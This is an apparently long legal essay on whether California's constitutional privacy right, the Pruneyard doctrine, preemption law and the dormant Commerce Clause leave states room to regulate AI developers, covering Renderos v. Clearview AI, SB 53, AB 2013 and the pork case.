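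Justice Mosk, dissenting in *Hill v. National Collegiate Athletic Assn*, accused the majority of having "all but abrogate[d]" the state constitutional right to privacy. Justice Kennard, in a separate opinion, accepted the majority's basic analysis and thought its extension of the right to private parties was the most important part of the decision. The SCOCAblog post *California’s constitutional privacy guarantee needs a reset* objects that *Hill* abandoned the compelling-interest test found in *White* and the ballot pamphlet.

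The pamphlet referred to a "compelling public need." But Cory had also assured voters that government could still collect information it legitimately needed, and Lucas relied on that passage. Lucas also pointed out that a bank or insurer pursues private aims and could almost never show a compelling public need, so a strict test would make most credit checks unconstitutional. That seems a good reason not to apply the test to every private business, but it does little to justify relaxing it for government.

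### Data companies and Clearview AI

Since *Hill*, most constitutional privacy claims have failed. SCOCAblog's *Using Proposition 11 to revive California's privacy right* puts the failure rate at 80 percent between 2009 and 2021. Federal judges applying the California right found no serious invasion when an app took personal data from people's phones, when a carmaker tracked the location of its vehicles, or when companies passed phone identifiers and locations to others. But in 2020, the federal appeals court for the western states revived claims that Facebook had tracked its users around the web after they logged out, and Facebook later settled for $90 million.

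*Renderos v. Clearview AI* is the main test of the privacy right against an AI company. Clearview copies photographs from sites such as Facebook and Venmo, and its software turns each face into a "faceprint" that it can match with a new picture. Clearview says its database holds more than 60 billion images. In 2021 two activist groups, Mijente and NorCal Resist, and four individuals sued Clearview and several local law enforcement agencies in Alameda County. They alleged that Clearview had used their likenesses commercially without permission, violated their right to privacy under article I, section 1, and broken the state's unfair competition law.

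Clearview filed a demurrer, which asks the judge to dismiss a complaint that would not describe a legal wrong even if every allegation were true. It also invoked California's anti-SLAPP statute, which lets defendants quickly dispose of meritless suits that target their speech on public issues. Judge Evelio Grillo of the Alameda County Superior Court denied both requests in November 2022.

Grillo saw nothing unlawful in copying photographs from the internet or in selling a product to the police. He understood the plaintiffs to be challenging the steps in between, when Clearview analyzed people's faces and kept the results in a database for sale, and he held that neither activity was speech. Clearview also argued that nobody can expect privacy in photographs posted on public websites. Grillo agreed with a federal judge in Illinois, who had rejected that argument in similar cases because the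 plaintiffs were complaining about the biometric data and not the photographs.

That reasoning could matter to other AI companies, which often defend their use of personal data by pointing out that anyone could see it online. If Grillo is right, a company may still invade someone's privacy by extracting sensitive information from public material. But he was ruling on the plaintiffs' allegations, before either side had presented evidence at trial.

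Grillo also rejected two federal constitutional defenses for now, though Clearview can raise both again if it loses. Clearview argued that a ruling against it would control its business outside California, in violation of the dormant Commerce Clause. Grillo said it was too early to decide what he might order. On Clearview's First Amendment defense, he wrote that California had a compelling interest in enforcing its privacy right, and that Clearview could argue later for a narrower remedy.

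Clearview could appeal immediately only on the anti-SLAPP question. A state appeals court ruled against the company on May 22, 2025, in an opinion by Justice Jeremy Goldman (Bloomberg Law, 2025). Biometric Update's *Clearview AI data harvesting not protected speech, says California appeals court* quotes the justices' view that Clearview's purpose was commercial, regardless of how its police customers used the results. Clearview also delivers those results in confidence, so they were hard to describe as a contribution to public debate. The court did not publish the opinion in the official reports, so other litigants in California generally cannot cite it as precedent.

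Swift (2025) reports in *Clearview AI faces 2027 privacy jury trial in California* that the appeal delayed the case by two and a half years, and that the trial court then set a trial for March 2027. By then, the courts had ruled only that the claims could proceed.

Morgan Mitruka, who wrote the SCOCAblog article and wants the plaintiffs to win, thinks a reasonable expectation of privacy may be the hardest element to prove. Mitruka argues that people post photographs on sites whose terms forbid this kind of copying, and that the public does not expect the police to be able to reconstruct a person's past movements. Clearview will probably reply that it helps solve crimes. Because Clearview is a private company, Mitruka expects the court to balance these interests rather than demand a compelling justification.

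Congress has not passed a biometric privacy law or a general privacy law (Schwartz, 2026, *Data Privacy Federalism 3.0*). *Renderos* resembles *Pruneyard* in that Clearview's federal defenses in the 2022 ruling came from the Constitution, not a statute. Federal privacy laws on particular subjects vary in how much room they leave the states. HIPAA's health privacy rule allows stricter state laws, while the Fair Credit Reporting Act displaces state rules on a list of subjects. Federal labor law has also defeated some employees' claims under the California privacy right.

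### Rights that the legislature creates

The legislature can also give people rights against private organizations. The First Amendment does not bind private universities such as Stanford. In 1992 the legislature passed the Leonard Law, which forbids private colleges to discipline students for speech that the First Amendment or California's speech clause would protect off campus. The law extends existing constitutional standards to private colleges without changing the standards themselves. It exempts religious colleges where the rule would conflict with their beliefs.

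Students soon used the Leonard Law against Stanford's ban on certain racist and other bigoted insults. In *Corry v. Stanford* (1995), a county judge held that the ban violated the law and rejected Stanford's argument that the law violated the university's own First Amendment rights. Stanford did not appeal, so the decision does not bind other courts.

The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 is more closely connected to the state constitution. In its opening findings, the legislature cited the 1972 amendment and the need to update the law for modern data collection. The act lets people see and delete the data that larger businesses hold about them and opt out of its sale. Voters strengthened it in 2020 with Proposition 24, which also created a privacy agency and required it to write rules on automated decisions.

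The agency finished those rules in 2025 and gave businesses until January 1, 2027, to comply with the part on automated decisions. That part applies when a business uses personal information and software to replace or substantially replace human judgment in significant decisions about someone's loan, housing, education, job or health care. The business must notify people in advance and explain on request how the system reached its result. It must also let them opt out unless it qualifies for an exception, such as offering an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

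Companies can avoid these duties if a human reviewer understands the system's output, considers other relevant information and has authority to change the result. The agency narrowed earlier drafts, which covered more uses of AI, after objections from business groups and Governor Gavin Newsom. The *2026 Spring Privacy Report* from Coblentz, a San Francisco law firm, reported that the agency was about to start auditing companies' compliance with the act.

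### Constitutional rights and regulatory statutes

The plaintiffs in *Renderos* can invoke the constitutional privacy right directly, without relying on an agency or a statute. A judge then applies *Hill*'s broad standards to what the company did. The legislature cannot repeal the right, although voters can amend it. But neither side can be sure what counts as a serious invasion until a court decides.

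In a regulatory statute, by contrast, the legislature can set exact duties and deadlines in advance and decide who may enforce them. Under the Consumer Privacy Act, individuals can sue mainly over certain data breaches, and the agency and the state attorney general enforce nearly everything else. Even when a statute lets people sue, judges may disagree about who qualifies. Manatt's *Reading the Fine Print* (2026) reports that two panels of the state appeals court split in 2026 over what a person must show to sue under California's law on license-plate cameras. California Courts' *Plaintiffs Must Show Actual Harm Under California's License Plate Scanner Law* (2026) summarizes the July ruling as holding that a "subjective belief" that a company has invaded one's privacy is not enough.

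Most AI rules are regulatory statutes. The attorney general enforces SB 53, the law on frontier models, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 243 lets people injured by a violation sue the operator of a companion chatbot. AB 2013, on training data, has no enforcement provision of its own. A court could hardly derive a duty to publish a safety framework from the constitution's words "and privacy." Developers have that duty only because the legislature imposed it, and a later legislature could repeal it by a majority vote with the governor's signature.

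## The argument that states may protect more than federal law does

Defenders of state AI laws need to show only that states are free to pass them, not that any constitution requires them. Their case still draws a good deal on an older argument about state constitutional rights, which a US Supreme Court justice made famous in the 1970s.

### Brennan and Sutton on state constitutions

Justice William Brennan, a former New Jersey judge, thought by the mid-1970s that the US Supreme Court was retreating from the rights it had recognized in the 1960s. In *State Constitutions and the Protection of Individual Rights*, Brennan (1977) urged state judges to protect those rights under their own constitutions. His examples of the retreat included *Lloyd* and *Hudgens*, the cases that ended First Amendment access to shopping malls. When the California Supreme Court gave the PruneYard students a right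 under the state constitution in 1979, it did roughly what he had recommended.

Brennan argued that a US Supreme Court ruling on a federal right should not settle the meaning of the matching state right, even if the wording is identical. He thought state judges should follow the ruling only if it persuades them. Like Justice Mosk in *Brisendine*, he pointed out that state constitutions had protected these rights first. He described federalism as a "double source of protection" and thought states had to do more as federal protection weakened.

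One of Brennan's examples concerned bank records. The California Supreme Court had ruled that bank customers could expect their records to stay private, so a bank could not simply hand them to the police. The US Supreme Court later decided the opposite under the Fourth Amendment, but its decision did not change California's rule. Brennan stressed that his own court could not review state rulings like California's.

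He was writing about protection from government, but most AI rules restrain companies. He also knew that federal statutes could override state law. As a New Jersey judge, he had drafted an opinion upholding an injunction against peaceful picketing, but had to withdraw it when the US Supreme Court held that federal law preempted state regulation of such picketing.

Jeffrey Sutton, a federal appeals judge appointed by George W. Bush, has made a similar case with less emphasis on expanding rights. In *Change Agents*, an excerpt from the book *51 Imperfect Solutions*, Sutton (2018) complains that lawyers usually challenge state laws under only the federal Constitution when they could also use the state constitution. In fifteen years on the bench, Sutton could recall only one case in which someone had seriously argued both.

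Sutton thinks state-by-state answers suit problems too complicated for a single solution. State constitutions are easier to amend than the federal one, so a state can correct its mistakes, and the US Supreme Court can wait to see what works before it imposes a national rule. School funding is a favorite example. In 1973 the Court held that the federal Constitution does not require states to fund their school districts equally, and reformers turned to state courts. Sutton defended Ohio's funding system in one of those cases, which partly inspired the book, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Sixth Circuit Judge Explores “Imperfect” Approach to Constitutional Law*.

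The point about complicated problems applies easily to AI, since nobody yet knows the best way to regulate chatbots. But Sutton mainly discusses how people can challenge state and local laws, and a developer could use the same advice against California by arguing that a disclosure law violates the state's own speech clause as well as the First Amendment. Sutton also doesn't assume that independent state courts will always protect more. A Federalist Society review of a later Sutton book credits it with changing the reviewer's belief that state judges may read their constitutions more broadly than the federal one but never more narrowly. If they did read them more narrowly, the federal minimum would still apply.

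### From the police power to AI rules

To get from these ideas to a defense of state AI laws takes four steps:

1. States have a general power to legislate for health, safety and welfare, and they need no federal permission to use it on AI companies.
2. When Congress has not legislated on a subject, its silence takes nothing away from that power.
3. *Pruneyard* confirms that a state may give people protections that they can enforce against private businesses, even where the federal Constitution gives them none, as long as the state does not violate the businesses' own federal rights.
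4. A state may therefore add protections against harm from AI until Congress validly displaces them.

The argument has a modest version and a strong one. In the modest version, states may act where federal law is silent. Steps 1 and 2 are enough to reach the conclusion in step 4. *Pruneyard* supports this version, but a state could regulate chatbots even if the case had never been decided, just as it regulates restaurants.

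The strong version needs all four steps and a fifth, that a state constitutional protection is harder for federal law to displace than an ordinary statutory one. *Pruneyard* does not establish the fifth step, because nobody in the case relied on a federal statute. Neither does Brennan's remark about unreviewable state decisions, because he was describing cases with no federal claim left to decide. Whether the step is right depends on the Supremacy Clause. Even if it is, it would not help SB 53, SB 243 or AB 2013, which are ordinary statutes. It might help the plaintiffs suing Clearview under the 1972 privacy amendment.

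The first two steps are fairly secure. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog explains that a federal policy preference does not override state law unless Congress acts or authorizes someone else to act. Estrada (2025) argues in the *Rutgers Law Record* that no federal statute preempts state AI regulation.

That is true of AI in general, but Congress has legislated on some of its uses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a company selling a hospital network an AI product that reads medical scans. The Food and Drug Administration would regulate the scan reader as a medical device, but no federal rule would cover the company's tools for drafting documents and scheduling patients. A state would therefore have much more room to regulate the scheduling tool than the scan reader.

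The third step matters when a company objects under the federal Constitution. xAI's challenge to AB 2013, the training-data law, resembles Sahadi's case in its takings claim as well as its compelled-speech claim. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, xAI argues that publishing the summaries would destroy the value of its trade secrets and so take its property without compensation. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published their summaries. In *Pruneyard*, Rehnquist rejected the takings claim largely because the owner had not shown that the students did any damage. The judge who refused to block AB 2013 similarly faulted xAI for "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. But a secret loses its value once a competitor reads it, whereas the PruneYard kept its customers,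 so a company with better evidence might do better than Sahadi did.

Few if any supporters of state AI laws seem to cite *Pruneyard* for this inference. Writers on technology usually cite it for its ruling on compelled speech. *Beyond Social Media Analogues* (Dickinson 2024) discusses laws in Texas and Florida that required social media platforms to carry users' posts regardless of viewpoint. One federal appeals court upheld the Texas law partly by comparing platforms to the PruneYard shopping center. Another blocked most of the Florida law because it thought a platform was more like a parade, whose organizers may choose who marches. The Supreme Court vacated both rulings in 2024. Dickinson thinks platforms resemble both shopping centers and parades, and that courts need a new doctrine.

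Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, comes closest to applying *Pruneyard* to AI. Mei argues that AI-generated content is protected speech and that courts will probably strike down most state rules on how platforms moderate it. Mei reads *Pruneyard* as helping a state only when nobody would attribute the visitor's speech to the owner and the owner's own speech is unaffected. Mei regrets the outcome and wants the Court to rethink First Amendment doctrine, but does not suggest that *Pruneyard* would save the state laws.

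### The presumption against preemption

If Congress passes an AI law that leaves unclear which state laws survive, defenders of the state laws would rely on the presumption against preemption. In *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp.* (1947), a dispute over federally licensed grain warehouses in Illinois, the Supreme Court said it would assume that Congress had not displaced the states' historic police powers unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose." Illinois still lost on most points because Congress had amended the warehouse statute to make federal authority exclusive.

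*Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) was more helpful to states. Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed, and sued the manufacturer under Florida law. The federal medical device statute expressly displaces state requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones, but the Court let her claims go forward. Justice Stevens relied on the presumption against preemption to read the clause narrowly, because states had long protected their residents' health and Congress had given injured patients no other remedy.

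Lohr's pacemaker reached the market through a quick review for devices similar to existing ones. The hypothetical scan reader in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* would take the same route if a comparable device existed, and an injured patient could then cite *Lohr*. However, the Court has since read the same clause to bar most claims about devices that passed the agency's full premarket review.

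Hung relies on *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), in which the Court held that federal rules on drug labels did not displace a Vermont patient's lawsuit. Federal regulation of drugs was extensive but not exclusive, and Hung thinks courts should treat AI the same way, especially when Congress displaces state protections without replacing them.

*Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016) is a serious problem for this part of the argument. Puerto Rico's public utilities could not pay their debts, and federal law did not let them use the bankruptcy procedure open to utilities in the states. Puerto Rico passed its own law to restructure the debts. The federal Bankruptcy Code bars states from binding creditors to such a restructuring without their consent, and the Court held that the bar covered Puerto Rico too. Justice Thomas wrote that when a statute contains an express preemption clause,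 the Court applies no presumption against preemption and looks to "the plain wording of the clause." The local law was preempted even though federal law gave the utilities no bankruptcy protection in its place.

Lower courts disagree about how far *Franklin* reaches. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia has kept applying the presumption against preemption to product liability claims, because states have traditionally governed that area. Other courts have often dropped the presumption when a statute has an express preemption clause. The presumption would therefore probably help defenders of a California AI law more if Congress passed a statute that did not mention state law than if it passed one with a broad preemption clause.

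Hung also doubts that a bare ban on state AI laws would be valid, which bears on the word "validly" in step 4. Congress may not order states to legislate or to refrain from legislating. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting, and explained that a preemption provision must regulate private parties rather than states. A statute that barred states from enforcing AI laws, and gave nobody else any rights or duties, might look like an order to refrain from legislating.

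*Murphy* also contains the likely reply to this objection. The Airline Deregulation Act, too, is worded as a ban on state laws, but the Court treated it as giving airlines a federal right to operate free of those laws. Congress could probably give AI developers a similar right, and careful drafting would weaken the objection further.

### Federal statutes that set floors

Congress has often let states protect more than federal law does, and several federal privacy statutes do so expressly. Under the health privacy law HIPAA, a state rule that conflicts with the federal one survives if it is "more stringent." The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which covers financial privacy, provides that a state law is not inconsistent with it merely because the state law offers protection "greater than the protection provided under this subchapter."

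The Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 limits what video businesses may reveal about the films their customers watch. Congress passed it after a newspaper published a list of films rented by Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee. The act displaces only state laws "that require disclosure prohibited by this section." A state may therefore forbid disclosures that the federal act allows.

Even when one federal statute lets states set stricter rules, another can preempt them. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act allows stricter state privacy laws, and California relied on this in 2003 when it passed a financial privacy law that let customers limit what banks shared with their corporate affiliates. In *American Bankers Association v. Gould* (2005), the Ninth Circuit held that the Fair Credit Reporting Act preempted part of that law, because the federal act's preemption clause covered the sharing of credit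 information among affiliates.

Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the liberal Center for American Progress, recommends the Clean Air Act as a model for AI regulation. Under that law, federal standards set a baseline and states may adopt stronger protections. Hung favors the same approach, in which Congress would name principles such as accountability and nondiscrimination and states could add to them.

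The Clean Air Act is a good precedent for letting states exceed federal standards on power plants and factories, but a poor one for cars. Cars are a better comparison for AI because companies sell the same model nationwide. The act generally forbids states to set their own emission standards for new cars. California can do so only with a federal waiver, and other states may then copy its rules. Alvarez cites California's vehicle program as a success that more than a dozen states have followed, and acknowledges that it recently lost its federal backing. Congress voted in 2025 to cancel the waivers.

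### The case made to Congress and the public

After the Senate voted 99–1 against the ten-year ban on state AI laws, House leaders considered adding a similar ban to the annual defense bill in November 2025. When that effort stalled, President Trump signed an executive order in December aimed at the state laws.

Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, argued that states had stepped in because Congress had not. Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, called California's AI laws a sign of "a healthy system at work." In Butler's view, the administration and its allies in Congress would not be seeking new restrictions if existing law already blocked the states. This suggests that existing law leaves states room to act, but a company can believe a state law is invalid and still want a statute that settles the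 question without years of litigation. Butler also warned that House bills on children's privacy and online safety would displace any state law that "relates to" their provisions, which could cover nearly every rule on how technology companies use data or design their products.

Alvarez accepts that preemption can be appropriate when Congress defines it narrowly and provides strong federal protections in return. The 2025 ban met neither condition. Its Senate version had no exemption for criminal laws, so it might have blocked a Utah statute on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It might also have prevented states from regulating how their own judges use AI. Alvarez adds that ten years is a long time in this field, since large language models did not exist ten years earlier.

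Some companies complain about a patchwork of state laws. Alvarez replies that many of these companies opposed the federal privacy bills that would have replaced it, and that Congress can step in when state laws actually conflict. In the 1990s, for example, courts reached conflicting decisions about whether websites were liable for what users posted, and Congress responded with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Section 230 preempts inconsistent state law, so the example supports waiting for a real conflict more than leaving states in charge.

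Alvarez is unusually frank about the 99–1 vote, attributing it to poor drafting and the constraints of the budget process rather than to near-unanimous opposition to a ban. Defenders of state laws often treat it as a decision by Congress in their favor. The vote also has little legal weight, because it left state laws unchanged and a later Congress can pass what that Senate rejected.

California officials made the same case but put more emphasis on what residents would lose. Tom Kemp, who heads the state's privacy agency, said the proposals would "rob millions of Californians of rights they already enjoy," according to the Daily Journal's *California pushes back as Congress tries to preempt state AI law* (2025). California Attorney General Rob Bonta (2025) wrote to congressional leaders that any federal AI law should be "a floor, not a ceiling." He argued that state regulation and innovation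 can coexist because California is home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies. He relied on the states' role in protecting health, safety and welfare, and did not mention *Pruneyard* or claim that California's constitution would protect its AI laws if Congress set a ceiling.

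## The argument for one national rule on AI

Bonta asked Congress for "a floor, not a ceiling," an arrangement that works well for shopping centers. The PruneYard is in one California city, and the petitioners' right to enter it changed nothing at malls in other states. But an AI developer trains a model once, often over several months, and then offers the same model everywhere. If California dictates how to train it, people in Texas also get a model trained under California's rules.

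People who want a single national rule on AI argue that one state's added protection soon becomes every state's rule, although nobody outside that state voted for it.

### What supporters want from Congress

In September 2025 a House subcommittee held a hearing called "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" The witnesses included Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

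Frazier (2025) argues in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* that developers cannot afford 50 different training runs, so any change they make for one state reaches the whole country. He thinks this violates the equality of the states because California's huge market gives its legislators more power over people in Ohio than Delaware's legislators have. People in Ohio cannot vote out either state's legislators.

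Frazier would therefore separate the development of AI from its use. Congress alone would regulate how companies develop the most advanced models, partly because such models might help someone make a biological weapon, which is a national danger. States would deal with harm where it happens, and could punish deceptive practices, set standards for the AI they buy and require disclosures in particular settings.

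Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, asked Congress for more specific legislation. It would expressly preempt state rules on frontier models and the labs that build them, and have the National Institute of Standards and Technology oversee the models' safety. It would also stop states from requiring companies to audit AI systems for bias in advance. A federal working group would try to settle other disagreements, such as how to define terms in child safety laws. States would keep their generally applicable laws and could still regulate AI in policing, schools and elections.

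Thierer suggested that Congress might also add light federal rules on transparency or liability, but did not make preemption depend on them. Hung and Alvarez object to this kind of preemption because it removes state protections without promising federal ones.

Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) make the case for startups in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. They wrote it for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and so has a financial interest in lighter regulation. They point out that a large company can absorb the cost of audits and impact assessments, whereas a startup may not employ a lawyer. They want Congress to write the rules for the national market and states to punish harmful uses such as fraud. For example, they see no constitutional problem with a New York proposal to make companies liable for chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals.

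A bipartisan House draft in 2026 made a similar distinction. It would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

The best recent example for this side is Florida, whose Republican attorney general wants to stop OpenAI from developing its products until a court finds them safe, according to CBS News' *Can states try to regulate AI technology?* (2026). Such an order would affect ChatGPT's users in every state. But Thierer's proposal might not prevent one if a state could obtain it under an ordinary consumer protection law, because he would leave those laws alone.

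### What courts can do without Congress

Frazier, Thierer and a16z think courts can already strike down some state AI laws. Thierer has the least confidence in this approach and told the subcommittee that Congress "should not wait for courts" to sort the valid laws from the invalid ones.

Their main legal tool is the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits state laws even when Congress has done nothing.

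At its core, the doctrine bans protectionism. In 1935, for example, the Court struck down New York laws that kept out-of-state farmers from selling milk in New York for less than the minimum price the state guaranteed its own farmers.

A law that treats everyone alike can still fail the balancing test in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a company to pack its Arizona cantaloupes inside the state, which would have required an unneeded $200,000 packing plant. The Court said an evenhanded law stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits."

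Companies have also argued that a state may not control what happens beyond its borders, even if its law doesn't favor local businesses. This extraterritoriality principle would help AI developers more than any other part of the doctrine, but the Supreme Court narrowed it sharply in 2023.

### The pork case

The Supreme Court case *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) concerned Proposition 12, which California voters passed in 2018. The law bans the sale in California of pork from breeding pigs kept in stalls too small to turn around in, or from their offspring.

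California imports almost all its pork, so farmers in states such as Iowa and North Carolina would bear most of the initial cost. Two farm groups sued, alleging that production costs would rise by 9.2 percent and that new housing and lost productivity would cost farmers between $290 million and $348 million. Processors sell parts of each pig in many states, so the groups said that even farmers who did not want to sell in California would have to comply. They did not claim that California favored its own farmers. The Biden administration supported the groups.

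All nine justices refused to adopt an "almost per se" rule against state laws that control commerce elsewhere. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, read the older price cases as cases about discrimination. He noted that many state laws, including income taxes that lead people to move away, affect behavior in other states. He distinguished Proposition 12, which covered only pork that companies chose to sell in California, from a law that directly regulates transactions elsewhere between people with no connection to the state.

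The justices divided over the *Pike* test. Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Barrett, thought that no judge could weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty. He also found, in a part of his opinion joined by Justices Thomas, Sotomayor and Kagan, that the farm groups had not alleged a substantial burden. Farmers could change all their barns, keep their California pork separate or leave the California market, and some smaller producers welcomed the new business.

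Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by Justices Alito, Kavanaugh and Jackson, would have sent the case back to the lower court. He thought that forcing changes on farmers who did not want to sell in California would harm the national market itself.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Do large effects in other states make a law invalid by themselves? | None | All nine |
| Can judges weigh costs like these against moral benefits? | Roberts, Alito, Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Gorsuch, Thomas, Barrett |
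| Did the farm groups plausibly allege a substantial burden? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson, Barrett | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan |

The farm groups therefore lost even though most justices agreed with them on each of the last two questions. In a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause Explained*, Perault and Ramaswamy reasonably call the decision "very splintered," but they misdescribe it in two places. They write that a majority found the burden insufficient, but only four justices did. They also write that the dissenters would have struck the law down, but the dissenters would have let the lower court weigh it.

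Barrett voted against the farm groups only because she thought judges could not compare their costs with the benefits California claimed. An AI company might win her vote against a state AI law whose benefits were easier to compare with its costs.

Frazier tried to distinguish the case in his testimony. "A pig is a pig," he told the subcommittee, whereas a model trained to meet one state's rules will differ from one trained to meet another's. But Gorsuch had already used the equality of the states against arguments like Frazier's, in a passage that only Thomas and Barrett joined. If a law became suspect because California's market is so large, he wrote, voters in small states would have more power over what their own stores sell than voters in large ones.

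The International Center for Law & Economics' *State Laws with Out Of State Economic Impacts* (2025) describes the decision as part of "a significant retreat" by the courts from policing state laws with effects in other states. People who share that view see the retreat as a reason to go to Congress, as Gorsuch told the pork producers to do.

### Frazier's obstruction doctrine

Frazier (2026) also proposes a way around the pork case. *The Obstruction Doctrine*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that courts should strike down state laws that obstruct the national market rather than merely burden it. A state law would be invalid if it closed off a national market, regulated a subject that needs one national rule, or undermined a long-running federal effort.

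He finds all of these ideas in *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925). Buck wanted to run a bus line between Seattle and Portland. Oregon agreed, but Washington refused him a permit because it thought the route already had enough service. Justice Louis Brandeis, writing for the Court, held that Washington was preventing competition, not protecting its roads. He added that the refusal defeated the purpose of Congress, which had helped pay for the highway.

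For AI, Frazier relies most on the need for a national rule. His main precedent is *Southern Pacific Co. v. Arizona* (1945), in which the Court struck down Arizona's 70-car limit on freight trains, although Congress had chosen not to regulate train lengths. Railroads would have had to break up long trains when entering the state and reassemble them when leaving.

Frazier thinks New York's RAISE Act fails for the same reason. The act requires frontier developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Frazier argues that a developer cannot train a model to satisfy New York, California and other states at once. He also condemns SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, because it would have made audits and a kill switch conditions of doing business in the state.

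Frazier's doctrine would not require Congress to replace the laws that courts struck down. Where Congress has no power to act, he writes, the result is "no rule at all," which he thinks the Constitution allows.

The pork decision leaves some room for Frazier's argument. Gorsuch set aside the old transport cases, remarking that "pigs are not trucks or trains," and an AI model that runs in every state at once is arguably more like a railroad than like pork. But in the same footnote he stressed that the Court has "only rarely" found that the Commerce Clause by itself bars states from regulating a whole subject. Frazier concedes that *Buck* is a dormant Commerce Clause case and that each part of his doctrine rests on only a handful of decisions.

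His comparison with trains also fits SB 1047 better than the RAISE Act. A railroad had to rebuild its trains, but a developer can publish a safety protocol and report an incident without building a second model.

### SB 53 and Minnesota's "nudification" ban

California's SB 53 does not discriminate against out-of-state companies. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) shows that the law covers developers based on how much computing they use, and that its heaviest duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Much of the industry is in California, so local companies bear a good part of the cost and can complain to their own legislators, which the pork producers mostly could not do.

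The law would probably survive the *Pike* test too. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, but they choose their own risk thresholds and safeguards. They must publish a report with each new model, but the system card they usually release counts if it contains the required information. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, though the state may accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead. None of this requires a separate training run. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that such paperwork does little for safety. If they are right, the law's benefits would count for less, but a court weighs benefits against burdens only if the company first shows a substantial burden.

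SB 53 is more vulnerable to an extraterritoriality challenge. Its definition of a frontier developer does not mention California, and its rules cover companies' internal use of models before any customer sees them. Large developers must regularly send California summaries of the catastrophic risks they have found in that internal use. California would be regulating work done in Texas if a company trained and tested its model entirely there.

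Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's memo for an industry group, treats state laws as more vulnerable when they regulate development in other states, especially if that development has little effect in the regulating state. California would answer that SB 53 concerns incidents that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and that an engineered virus would spread across state lines.

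The extraterritoriality principle still has some force after the pork case. In 2025 a federal appeals court used it to strike down a Minnesota law that controlled the prices drug makers charged wholesalers in sales outside the state. Unlike SB 53, that law regulated prices.

A rule about what people do with AI inside a state is safer from legal challenge. Since August 2026, Minnesota has banned "nudification" technology, which adds realistic intimate body parts to someone's picture, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. The ban applies equally to local and outside companies and is meant to protect the public from sexualized fake images. A company can comply by turning off the feature for users in Minnesota. Arnold & Porter's lawyers think a *Pike* claim is unlikely to succeed when a company can separate its markets in this way.

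xAI, which is also challenging California's AB 2013, sued to block the Minnesota ban shortly before it took effect. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, its complaint relies only on the First Amendment. The judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited so long to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. He found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favored the state, as Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports. xAI has appealed.

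SB 53 is therefore the more exposed of the two under the Commerce Clause, though it would probably survive.

### What differing state laws cost

Supporters of state laws reply that companies can comply with different rules in different places. The Harvard Law Review blog essay traces the assumption that they cannot to *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), in which a federal judge blocked a New York law on adult material online because websites could not tell where their readers were. Platforms can now locate users and change features state by state. AI companies already adjust their products to privacy laws around the world.

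This answers complaints about rules on how a product behaves. For example, an operator can show SB 243's chatbot disclosure only to Californians. It would not answer Frazier's point about training if a state dictated how to train a model. Nor does it help developers who publish their models for anyone to download. Perault and Ramaswamy point out that such a developer cannot keep a model out of New York, even by forbidding its use there. Arnold & Porter's lawyers are unsure how courts would treat this, because a judge might regard giving a model away as a business choice that the Commerce Clause does not protect.

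Many companies already do what the strictest states require. The California legislature found that major developers were publishing safety frameworks before SB 53 required them to, though not always consistently or in enough detail. A developer that writes one framework to satisfy California can probably use most of it in New York.

Thierer's two main complaints are that state laws form a conflicting patchwork and that California and New York are setting the rules for everyone. These complaints are partly at odds if companies follow one strict state's rules nationwide, since the more closely they do so, the less the patchwork costs them. His objection to those states deciding for the whole country would stand even if compliance cost nothing.

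Good figures on cost are scarce. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a legislative estimate that AB 1018, a California bill on testing AI systems for discriminatory effects, might cost local governments hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That estimate doesn't measure what developers would pay to comply with many state laws.

They also cite a study that found that small companies' profits fell by 12 percent after Europe's privacy law, compared with less than 5 percent for large ones. This is useful evidence that heavy regulation hurts small firms most. But the European law is a single set of rules for the whole EU, so the study cannot measure the cost of differing rules. The study also suggests that a strict national law could hurt startups. Thierer gives no figure in his testimony and refers readers to estimates by the analyst Will Rinehart. The Harvard Law Review essay has no cost data for the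 other side either.

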